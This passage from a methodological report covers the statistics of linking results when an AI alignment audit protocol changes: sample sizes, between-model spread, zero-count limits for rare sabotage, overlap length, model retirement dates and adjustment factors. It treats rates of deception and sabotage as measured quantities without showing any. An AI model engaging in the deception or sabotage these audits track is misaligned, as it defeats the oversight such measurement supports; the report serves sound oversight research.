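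Here *n* is the number of scenarios, *K* is the number of runs of each scenario under each protocol, and *δ* is the break that the developer wants to detect. The terms *σ*₁² and *σ*₂² are the variances between runs of the same scenario under the old and new protocols. The term *ω*² measures how much the break differs from scenario to scenario, and would be zero if the new protocol shifted every scenario by the same amount.

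The table applies this to a change from 5% to 7.5%, again with ten runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.3 between runs. It treats the scenarios as a sample from a wider set.

| Scenarios | Correlation between a scenario's rates under the two protocols | Scenarios per protocol | Runs per protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| All replaced | 0 | 543 | 5,430 |
| Shared | 0.5 | 327 | 3,270 |
| Shared | 0.8 | 197 | 1,970 |

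Sharing the scenarios reduces the number of runs by 40% to 64% in this example. It also means writing fewer scenarios, because a developer that replaces them all needs 543 old ones and 543 new ones. Few developers have nearly that many, so a complete replacement usually gives them a bridge between two particular sets of scenarios. This bridge can still link one published series to another, but it cannot show whether the new scenarios are harsher or just happen to cover different situations.

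Pairing helps less if a new auditor model turns the same instructions into a very different conversation. If only the judge changes, rescoring the same transcripts removes the variation between runs as well. Repeats have diminishing returns. In Miller's example with 198 shared questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 points to 7.5, but an unlimited number of answers would lower it only to 6.6.

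The Petri audit in *Alignment Forecasting* used a paired design, running the same 1,500 scenarios on versions of a model trained on differently filtered data. On the judge's scale from 1 to 10, the average scores of two versions differed by 0.12, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.25 that allows for clustering by kind of failure. This implies a standard error of about 0.06, so an audit of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.17. The audit could not distinguish two smaller differences, of 0.03 and 0.04, from zero.

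A single correlation for all scenarios is an approximation, since some scenarios may give the same result every time while others vary. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) compares a standard error that assumes one common correlation with one that does not. If the two disagree, the assumption is probably wrong, and the developer should be wary of a sample size based on it.

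### Why runs cannot replace models

So far the calculations concern the break on one model. A developer usually wants to apply the result to other models as well, and the break may differ between them. Write the true break on model *j* as

*b*ⱼ = *μ* + *u*ⱼ

where *μ* is the average break over all models of this kind and *u*ⱼ is model *j*'s departure from it. The between-model spread *s* is the standard deviation of these departures. If the developer tests *J* models and measures each one's break with a standard error *e*, then

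standard error of the average break = √((*s*² + *e*²)/*J*)

More runs make *e* smaller, but they do nothing to *s*. Even with unlimited runs, the standard error cannot fall below *s*/√*J*.

Predicting the break for a model outside the study is harder still. The prediction is the average break of the tested models, so it inherits the error in that average, and the new model also has a departure of its own. With unlimited runs, the standard deviation of the prediction error is

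*s*√(1 + 1/*J*)

The table shows 95% intervals assuming a between-model spread of 2 percentage points. The intervals leave out sampling noise. They use the *t* distribution because the developer has to estimate the spread from the same few models.

| Models tested | Interval for the average break | Interval for another model's break |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | ±3.2 points | ±7.1 points |
| 8 | ±1.7 points | ±5.0 points |
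| 16 | ±1.1 points | ±4.4 points |
| 100 | ±0.4 points | ±4.0 points |

The interval for the average keeps shrinking as the developer tests more models, but the interval for another model never gets below about 3.9 points, because that model's own departure from the average remains unknown.

Suppose the developer has four models and measures each break with a standard error of 1 point. The standard deviation of the prediction error is then 2.29 points. Quadrupling the number of runs lowers it to 2.25, while testing four more models instead lowers it to 2.15. The extra models also give a better estimate of the spread. If the measured spread is 2 points, the true value could easily be between 1.1 and 7.5 with four models, but the range narrows to about 1.3 to 4.1 with eight.

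### How large the spread might be

No public study reports the between-model spread for a complete change of alignment audit, but related tests give some idea of its size. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks for bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and excessive refusal. Each model answered directly and through three kinds of scaffold, the software that organises a model's work. The table shows how each scaffold changed the percentage of safe answers. The averages and spreads are calculated from the published results for each model.

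| Scaffold | Average change, points | Between-model spread, points | Range over six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model can reason in steps and use simple tools | −0.8 | 2.1 | −2.8 to +2.4 |
| A second copy of the model criticises the answer | −0.8 | 2.9 | −3.9 to +3.8 |
| Model splits the question into parts and combines the answers | −7.0 | 7.2 | −15.5 to +0.9 |

Each cell has about 2,000 questions or more, so sampling error explains little of the spread in the last row and only part of it in the first two. Gringras finds that the first two scaffolds are equivalent to direct questioning on average, within a margin of 2 points. Some models' scores still shift by almost 4 points, so equivalence on average does not rule out a break for individual models.

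Based on these six models, the 95% prediction interval for the third scaffold's effect on a seventh model would run from a fall of 27 points to a rise of 13, about 20 points either side of the average. That range is too wide for the average to be useful as an adjustment.

The spread across models can also depend on the behaviour being measured. Gringras had five models answer the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. On sycophancy, the open-ended form raised the share of good answers by 2.9 points for GPT-5.2 and 32.9 for Claude Opus 4.6. The spread across the five models was 12.6 points, and sampling error explains only a small part of it. On bias, the spread was 2.5 points, which could be entirely noise.

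Changing the judge seems to have a more uniform effect. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark of how well models recognise and respond to physical risks, had two other judges rescore five models' answers. No score moved by more than 1.5 points, and the spread was between 0.1 and 1.1 points. This fits the results of Gautam and colleagues, who argue that judges disagree mainly about the overall level of scores, so much of the disagreement cancels in comparisons between models. Differences between auditor models did not cancel this way. But *EmbodiSafety* gives its judges reference answers. A judge rating deception in a long conversation has more room to apply its own standards or favour its own family of models.

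These benchmarks differ from alignment audits in many ways, so the numbers are only a rough guide. A spread of 2 points looks reasonable for a moderate change of protocol, too low for a new auditor model with new scenarios, and perhaps too high for a new judge alone.

These formulas also assume that the tested models are a random sample of the models the developer cares about. This assumption would have failed for METR's change of suite, which shifted the results of older and newer models in opposite directions. Models from the same developer may also respond similarly to a change. If eight models come from two families of four, and breaks within a family have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 2.5 and the eight models provide about as much information as three independent ones. The intervals above are therefore best-case figures.

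### Rare behaviours and zero counts

The most serious kinds of behaviour, such as sabotage, may not appear at all in an audit of a few hundred runs. This does not show that the rate is zero. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *q* of independent runs, the chance of seeing nothing in *N* runs is (1 − *q*)^*N*. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence:

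upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*)

For 300 runs, the limit is 0.99%, and 3/*N* is a good approximation. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) uses the exact formula to check how often a detector of AI-written text would wrongly flag human writing. Bringing the limit below 0.1% takes 2,995 documents with no false alarms. According to the paper, the formula can fail if several documents share an author. The same problem arises if 300 runs come from only 30 scenarios and the developer wants to generalise to others. If runs of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.3, the 300 runs are equivalent to about 81 independent runs, and the limit rises to roughly 3.6%.

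Suppose the old protocol finds sabotage in 0 of 300 runs and the new one finds it in 3 of 300. The ratio of the new rate to the old one is undefined, because the old rate is zero. Analysts often add a small number to both counts to get around this, but the result depends heavily on the number they choose. Adding 0.5 makes the ratio 7, and adding 0.1 makes it 31. A proper 95% interval for the ratio starts at about 0.4 and has no upper limit, so the new protocol might find sabotage less often than the old one. If both protocols have the same number of runs and the old one finds no sabotage, the new one must find at least six cases for the difference to be statistically significant.

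A person or a judge may need to see a rare behaviour more than once to recognise it as something new. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) assumes that its reviewers will catch any new kind of bad behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample. To have a 95% chance of seeing ten or more cases of a behaviour that occurs in 0.1% of runs, a study needs about 15,700 runs, five times as many as the zero-count rule gives.

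A developer could get enough cases to measure a break by using scenarios that provoke the behaviour more often. But the new protocol might affect milder scenarios differently, so the result might not apply to them. If a behaviour appears under neither protocol, the developer can report only an upper limit on its rate under each, with no adjustment factor.

### A worked design

Suppose a developer has eight stored models and 150 scenarios that work with both protocols. It runs every scenario ten times on every model under each protocol:

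8 models × 150 scenarios × 10 runs × 2 protocols = 24,000 runs

Each model gets 1,500 runs under each protocol. The calculations treat the 150 scenarios as fixed and assume a rate of about 5% under the old protocol, a correlation of 0.3 between runs of the same scenario and a between-model spread of 2 points. The table compares this design with two others with the same total number of runs. A break is detectable if the design has an 80% chance of finding it, and the average break is the average over all similar models.

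| Models | Runs per scenario and protocol | Detectable break on one model | Detectable average break | 95% interval for another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 1.4 points | 4.4 points | ±7.2 points |
| 8 | 10 | 2.0 points | 2.5 points | ±5.1 points |
| 16 | 5 | 3.0 points | 1.7 points | ±4.4 points |

Spreading the runs over more models makes the result for each model less precise but the average more precise. The design in the first row is best for a developer that only wants to connect the old and new scores of four particular models. The design in the third row is better for learning what the new protocol does in general, but few developers have sixteen comparable models they can still run.

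With eight models, the design could detect a rise from 5% to 7% on a single model. If the developer wanted the result to hold for other scenarios of the same kind, the smallest detectable rise would be from 5% to about 7.9%, even if scenarios' rates under the two protocols had a correlation of 0.8.

The design is much worse at detecting changes in rare behaviours. If a model never attempts sabotage in 1,500 runs, its rate on these scenarios could still be 0.2%. Pooling all eight models gives 12,000 runs per protocol. If the models behave alike and the runs are independent, that is enough to detect a rise from 0.1% to about 0.25%, but not a smaller one.

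For a ninth model, the bridge's prediction has a margin of about 5 points either way, which is as large as the rate itself. If the old protocol still works, the developer can run it on the ninth model alongside the new protocol. This takes 1,500 extra runs and measures that model's own break to within about 1.4 points.

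## How long to overlap and how to adjust older results

A developer that runs its old audit protocol on each new model has to stop at some point, because the runs cost money and providers withdraw the AI models used as auditor and judge. Statistical agencies often run old and new surveys side by side for a year or more, but most of their reasons don't apply to an AI model with fixed weights (the numbers that determine how it responds). There seems to be no published standard for bridging alignment audits, so any advice or calculation below without a cited source is this report's own reasoning from the survey cases.

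### Why surveys overlap for so long

A new travel questionnaire might raise the number of reported trips more in August than in January, and an agency that compared the two methods only in winter would miss the difference. Rotating panels also take time to complete. In the UK's labour force survey, for example, each group of households stays for five quarters.

Interviewers also have to learn the new method, and van den Brakel and colleagues warn in their guidance on survey transitions that an agency may therefore be unable to use data from the first part of a parallel run. They also suggest a longer run when there are too few interviewers for a large one, in which case the extra length makes up for limited staff.

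A stored model behaves the same way in August as in January, apart from random variation, and retains nothing from its previous audit. A developer can also do many runs at once. Two of the survey problems still apply, but less strongly. Scenarios that use live web pages or recent coding sessions change over time, so the developer should run both protocols on them in the same week. The engineers also learn from one run to the next, even though the auditor model doesn't. They will probably spend the first few weeks fixing broken tools and ambiguous scoring instructions, and results from before those fixes effectively come from a different protocol.

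### Months or model generations

A longer overlap is useful because new models arrive during it. Auditing the same eight stored models every month for a year would give twelve estimates of the same eight breaks. The developer would still know little about the ninth model, whose break the eight-model design above could predict only to within about 5 points. If the developer continues the old protocol until the ninth model arrives, it can measure that break directly. It can also see whether breaks are drifting from one generation to the next, as they did when METR's new tasks lowered the results of early models and raised those of later ones.

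An overlap of a fixed number of months could cover few models or many. Anthropic released five Opus models between February and September 2026, six to ten weeks apart, judging by the earliest retirement dates in its *Model deprecations*, which for these models are a year after release. The community release tracker endoflife.date lists GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, seven weeks later. At that rate, a year's overlap would cover six or seven models, more than most developers would want to audit twice.

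The pace of releases can also change abruptly. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in late November 2026 and moved the early training of its next model from November to January. After such a pause, a developer that had promised to overlap two protocols for two generations would have to maintain both for an unknown time. ONS found that running two labour force surveys together affected the quality of both, and a small audit team could have the same problem. It is also unclear what counts as a generation. Two releases from the same base model may respond to a new protocol in much the same way, so the second would add little information.

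The strongest objection to counting the overlap in generations is that the old protocol may stop working before the next generation arrives, so the overlap also needs an end date. A reasonable plan is to bridge all the stored models immediately, then keep running the old protocol at a reduced scale until it has covered two substantially retrained models or its judge or auditor model is withdrawn, whichever comes first. One new model is enough to reveal a large error in the bridge's prediction, and a second lets the developer see whether the errors go in the same direction.

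### The Dutch travel survey's staged transition

Statistics Netherlands changed its national travel survey in stages in 1998. Each month it drew 14,650 addresses and divided them at random between the old and new methods. In the first two quarters, it used the old method for 13,000 addresses and the new one for 1,650. It gradually reversed these numbers over the last two quarters, and in 1999 it used only the new method. The transport ministry paid part of the extra cost.

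If the new method had failed, the office could still have published figures from the old one. It also had time to find out whether its staff could keep in close contact with 13,000 households a month, as the new method required. The disadvantage is a less precise estimate of the break. For simple random samples, its standard error is about 1.6 times as large with a split of 13,000 and 1,650 as with an even split of the same addresses.

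Van den Brakel and colleagues present this as an example, not as a rule for other surveys. They generally advise agencies to finish their pilots and settle the new method before starting to measure the break. They call combining the two stages perilous, because an agency that finds a fault during the main experiment often has no time or money to repeat the experiment. The travel survey's experiment carried some of this risk because it also tested whether the new fieldwork was manageable.

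An audit could follow the same stages, with a trial on one or two models to find faults, then a full bridge on all the stored models, and finally a small number of old-protocol runs on each new release. For the last stage, running each of the eight-model design's 150 scenarios once under the old protocol, instead of ten times, would take only 150 extra runs and would measure a new model's break to within about 3.1 points, assuming the same fixed scenarios and rates. That is more precise than predicting the break from the other eight models.

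A longer overlap can also show whether an adjustment works. The Dutch crime survey of 2005 replaced both home interviews and a telephone survey about the police, and it ran in parallel with the telephone survey. Among people who had been in contact with the police, 61.8% were satisfied in the old survey and 52.4% in the new one. Because of this break, the interior ministry, which used the old figures to evaluate the police, kept the old survey going for another year.

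Van den Brakel and colleagues used the 2005 break to predict the new survey's 2006 result from the old survey's. They predicted 54.2%, and the new survey found 55.1%. The difference has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the test could easily have missed an error of 3 or 4 points. Still, few adjustments get even this much checking. A developer can make a similar check by writing down the break it expects for a new model before running the old protocol on it.

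### How long models remain available

Re-running an audit requires access to the target, the auditor model and the judge. Providers publish retirement dates for their models, and the table shows these dates for eight of the models that Anthropic used for the first two versions of Petri.

| Petri version | Model | Role | Withdrawal date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | auditor and judge | 15 June 2026 |
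| | Claude Opus 4.1 | auditor and judge | 5 August 2026 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | auditor and judge | 16 October 2026 at the earliest |
| | GPT-5 | auditor and judge | 11 December 2026 |
| 2.0, January 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | judge | 9 March 2026 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | auditor | 30 November 2026 |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | judge | 22 January 2027 |
| | GPT-5.1 | auditor and judge | 1 April 2027 |

Google's *Gemini deprecations* lists only the preview version of Gemini 3 Pro. If Anthropic used that version as the judge, outsiders could repeat the January 2026 protocol exactly for about two months, because the model was shut down less than four months after its release. The shutdown date for Gemini 2.5 Pro comes from a June 2026 version of Google's list and may have changed. According to a question on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, one Google page gave no shutdown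 date for that related model while another gave 20 October. Cloud platforms run by other companies can also keep a model longer, so an auditor should check them before concluding that a model is unavailable.

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. OpenAI gives at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but may withdraw a preview after as little as two weeks. It sometimes sells dedicated capacity that keeps a model running after its shutdown date. OpenAI can also remove a model from a product without shutting it down. According to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT in March 2026 but remained available to developers through the API, the interface that other software uses. An auditor could therefore still test the model after March, but not the complete ChatGPT product that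 people had used.

A company can preserve a model without keeping it available. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic still retires models from public use because the cost of serving them grows roughly in proportion to their number, and it acknowledges that researchers lose models they need for comparative studies. It made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it offers through the API on request, but *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* does not promise the same for other retired models. OpenAI's and Google's retirement pages don't mention preserving weights, though either company may still keep them.

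A developer can therefore often bridge its own models long after outside auditors have lost access, although the developer's protocol may still depend on another company's judge, as Petri's did. The safest judge for a long series may be an open-weight model, since an auditor can keep its own copy. Newer judges will be better, but the old copy could still be useful solely for linking old and new results if it scores consistently.

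Some changes are harder to notice than a withdrawal. The data platform Databricks announced that from 19 November 2026 it would redirect requests for Gemini 3.6 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. An audit that used the older model as judge through this service could therefore change judges without anyone editing the protocol. Anthropic also removed the temperature setting, which controls how random a model's output is, from the October 2026 version of its API. Earlier API versions already reject unusual temperatures for its newer models, so a developer that had set its judge to an unusual temperature could not keep that setting when moving to a newer Claude model. OpenAI's evaluation tools were also due to shut down on 30 November 2026.

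### Swapping teams and infrastructure

Suppose the routine audit team finds unwanted behaviour in 4% of runs under the old protocol, while the team that built the new protocol finds it in 8% under the new one. The teams then swap protocols and test the same model again. As in the 1994 labour force redesign, the swap can separate the effect of the new protocol from the effect of who runs it. The same precaution applies to cloud providers and time limits.

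| | Old protocol | New protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Routine team | 4% | 7% |
| Development team | 5% | 8% |

The new protocol adds 3 points and the development team adds 1. If the teams had not swapped protocols, the developer would have estimated the break at 4 points. The swap requires no extra runs, because each team can do half the runs under each protocol. If each interviewer uses only one method, van den Brakel and colleagues advise assigning interviewers at random so that neither method gets the more experienced staff. A developer can assign runs to teams and machines at random for the same reason.

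### Choosing an adjustment factor

Once the developer has measured a break, it may want to adjust results for older models that it can no longer run. Suppose the bridge model shows a behaviour in 2% of runs under the old protocol and 3% under the new one. A withdrawn model had a rate of 20% under the old protocol. There are three common ways to estimate its rate under the new one:

- An additive factor adds the difference of 1 point, which gives 21%.
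- A ratio factor multiplies by 3/2, which gives 30%.
- An odds-ratio factor multiplies the odds, which are the probability that the behaviour occurs divided by the probability that it does not. The odds rise from 0.02/0.98 to 0.03/0.97, a factor of 1.515. Multiplying the old model's odds of 0.25 by 1.515 gives 0.379, which is a rate of 27.5%.

Van den Brakel and colleagues describe additive and ratio factors and propose another for percentages, which they used for satisfaction with the police. It is additive, but the amount it adds shrinks as the old result approaches 0% or 100%:

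adjusted result = *y* + Δ × *y*(1 − *y*) / [*y*₀(1 − *y*₀)]

where *y* is the old result to be adjusted, *y*₀ is the bridge model's old result and Δ is the measured break. For the 20% result it gives 28.2%. The next table applies all four factors to a wider range of old results.

| Old result | Additive | Ratio | Odds ratio | Damped additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.75% | 0.76% | 0.75% |
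| 2% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 20% | 21% | 30% | 27.5% | 28.2% |
| 80% | 81% | 120% | 85.8% | 88.2% |

All four methods give the same result at 2% because that is where the bridge measured the break. At 80%, the ratio gives an impossible result. An additive factor can too. For example, if the new protocol lowers rates by 1 point, an old result of 0.5% becomes −0.5%. The damped version usually avoids this problem, but if the new protocol had raised the bridge model's rate from 2% to 5%, the damped version would turn an old result of 90% into 104%. The odds ratio always gives a result between 0% and 100%.

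Staying within that range doesn't make a factor right. The choice should depend on why the results changed:

- An additive factor is defensible if the new judge wrongly flags a small, fixed share of harmless runs. In the example that share would be just over 1%, and the old result of 20% would become 20.8%, close to the additive answer of 21%.
- A ratio is defensible if the old protocol missed a fixed share of the cases that the new one finds. For a ratio of 3/2, it would have missed a third of them. It could then never have given a result above 67%, so a higher old result would disprove the assumption.
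- An odds ratio suits a new protocol that makes every model somewhat more likely to misbehave, or a lower cutoff on the judge's scale. It is still an approximation, since nothing guarantees that every model's odds rise by the same factor.

Reading the runs whose classification changed can help a developer choose between these explanations. If only the judge changed, a person can read the rescored transcripts to check whether the additional cases are real. Testing a second stored model with a high rate is even more useful. If its rate was near 20% under the old protocol, 1,500 runs under each protocol would easily distinguish a new rate of 21% from one of 30%. Distinguishing 27.5% from 30% would take more runs.

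The choice of adjustment factor mattered little for the Dutch police figures because they stayed between 62% and 68% under the old survey. Audit results can differ tenfold between models, so two reasonable adjustment factors can give very different adjusted results. It is therefore safest to adjust only older results that are close to a rate measured in the bridge study or fall between two such rates.

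### Separate factors for separate behaviours

A new judge may affect deception and sabotage as differently as the 1992 crime questions affected assault and robbery, so each behaviour should have its own adjustment factor. But a rare behaviour may have too few cases to estimate one. Van den Brakel and colleagues had a similar problem with 25 police regions. When they used the national break for every region, their predictions had a standard error of about 3.2 points. With a separate break for each region, it would have been between 5.3 and 5.9.

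Only one region's result differed significantly from the prediction based on the national break, which is about what chance would produce. But each comparison had a standard error of about 5 points, so the comparisons could have missed regional differences of 10 points. A developer that uses one adjustment factor for several rare behaviours likewise accepts possible bias in return for less noise. It should do so only for behaviours that the new protocol is likely to affect in the same way, such as two forms of deception under a new deception rule.

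Separate adjustment factors can also produce categories that don't add up to the total. Suppose a developer puts each bad run in one of two categories. After adjustment, deception is 6.5% with a standard error of 1.0, sabotage is 0.9% with a standard error of 0.2, and the total is 8.0% with a standard error of 0.5. The two categories add up to 7.4%, which is 0.6 points below the total.

Van den Brakel and colleagues give a method that changes the least precise figures most. If the errors are treated as independent, the method divides the 0.6-point gap between the total and the sum of the two rates in proportion to the squared standard errors. Deception rises by 0.47 to 6.97%, sabotage rises by 0.02 to 0.92%, and the total falls by 0.12 to 7.88%, so the two rates add up to the total apart from rounding. This adjustment would be wrong for a judge that can score one run on several dimensions,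 because the separate rates need not add up to the total.

### Carrying the uncertainty forward

An adjusted result contains the sampling error of the original result and the error in the factor. For an additive factor,

variance of adjusted result = variance of old result + variance of break

For a ratio, the squared relative errors add up approximately:

(relative error of adjusted result)² = (relative error of old result)² + (relative error of ratio)²

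The relative error is the standard error divided by the estimate. The table below applies these formulas, and the equivalent one for odds, to the old result of 20%. It assumes that each measured rate (2%, 3% and 20%) comes from 1,500 independent runs.

| Factor | Adjusted result | Standard error, points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 21% | 1.2 | 19% to 23% |
| Odds ratio | 27.5% | 4.9 | 19% to 38% |
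| Ratio | 30% | 7.2 | 19% to 48% |

The additive factor has the narrowest interval because it assumes that a break measured at 2% is the same size at 20%, whereas the other two factors multiply the measured break and its error. This is not a reason to prefer the additive factor, because its interval will be centred on the wrong value if the true effect is a ratio. Van den Brakel and colleagues similarly note that their own formulas do not include the bias from choosing the wrong model.

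These intervals also leave out differences between models. Suppose the true ratio varies from model to model with a standard deviation of 0.2 on a logarithmic scale. The bridge model and the withdrawn model then both differ from the average, so the interval for the ratio widens to about 15% to 62%. An interval that wide may be of little use to readers, but reporting it is more honest than reporting 30% with no interval.

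An error in an adjustment factor affects every old result that the developer adjusts with it. If the estimated break is 1 point too large, an additive factor makes all the old results 1 point too high, but comparisons between them stay correct. Someone who only wants to compare two old models should therefore use the original figures. The adjustment adds uncertainty only when someone compares results from before and after the protocol change.

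### Errors over several changes

Each change of protocol adds another link between the oldest and newest results. If the links have independent errors, their variances add up. Four links with a standard error of 1 point each give

√(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2 points

and a 95% interval of about 3.9 points either way. A bias that always goes in the same direction grows faster. If every link overstates the break by half a point, four links overstate it by 2 points, and more runs will not help.

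The US labour force questionnaire kept its 1967 wording until 1994, but Anthropic replaced the first version of Petri after three months. At one change a quarter, an audit series would have four links within a year. Van den Brakel and colleagues warn that adjustments become more doubtful the further they are from the overlap. They cite a study of UK public spending in which an exact recalculation of the series differed substantially from the linked series.

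A developer with a stored model can avoid most of this accumulated error. It can audit one of the original models under the fifth protocol and compare the result with that model's score under the first, without rerunning the first protocol or the three in between. If the two scores have a combined standard error of 1 point, so does the direct link. A developer that audits the same model once under every protocol gets the same benefit, because the intermediate scores cancel when it adds the links. The square-root rule above applies to links that use fresh runs or different models each time.

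The direct link still measures the total break on one old model, and the break may be different on a recent one. Keeping two or three models from different generations for this link would show whether the break differs between them. It would also let the series continue if one of them became unavailable.

### When to adjust and when to declare a break

Organisations differ in how they treat older results after a change of method. Van den Brakel and colleagues describe a cautious option in which the agency reports the break for the overlap period and leaves the rest of the series alone. This requires no assumption about other years, but it often disappoints users who want an uninterrupted series. Van den Brakel and colleagues also see a case for an official adjusted series, because otherwise every user will make a slightly different one. US agencies have left their official labour force series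 unadjusted and marked one year of the crime survey as not comparable. METR has printed old and new estimates side by side.

In an alignment audit, the developer should publish both figures by default whenever it can run both protocols on a model. The main reason is that readers get two measured results and don't have to trust an adjustment. They can also see which models' results changed most. Publishing both figures takes extra runs. It can also confuse people who want one number, so the developer should say which protocol it will use from then on.

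Adjusting an older result makes sense when nobody can run the model any more, if the protocol change shifted results by similar amounts for similar models and the old result is close to the rates measured in the bridge study. The developer should publish the adjustment factor itself, because it knows its protocols better than outside readers do, and some of them will otherwise work out a worse one. It should print the original and adjusted results side by side, with an interval for each, and label the adjusted one as an estimate.

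Declaring a break is best when the uncertainty is larger than the differences readers care about, or when the new protocol measures something else under the same name. If "deception" used to mean false statements and now includes leaving things out, adjusting older results by a single factor would treat two different quantities as one. The strongest argument for declaring a break is that a visible gap shows readers that nobody knows what happened, which a smooth adjusted line may hide. The developer can still publish the bridge results so others can judge the decision.

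In the earlier example, the release limit was 5% under the old protocol, one model went from 4% under the old protocol to 7% under the new one, and its successor scored 6% under the new one. Converting the limit to the new protocol gives 8% with an additive factor, 8.7% with an odds ratio and 8.75% with a ratio. The successor is below all three, so the choice of factor doesn't affect the decision. But if the break varies between models with a standard deviation of 2 points, the successor's rate under the old protocol could still have been above 5%. A developer that relies on such a limit should therefore run the old protocol on the successor itself.

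A developer with several reasonable adjustment factors to choose from could pick the one that makes its new model look best, perhaps without meaning to. Van den Brakel and colleagues explain that experimenters normally set out their hypotheses, decision rules and analysis in advance. Before auditing the new model, a developer could likewise publish which factor it will use and the conditions under which it would declare a break in the series.

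Van den Brakel and colleagues recommend separate documentation for every redesign. It should give the reasons for the change, describe both designs, and report the revised results and the estimated breaks. It should also explain how the agency measured the breaks, what probably caused them and how users can deal with them. For an audit, the documentation should also include the exact versions and settings of the auditor model and judge, and the date on which each becomes unavailable. The developer should keep the transcripts so that a future judge can score them.
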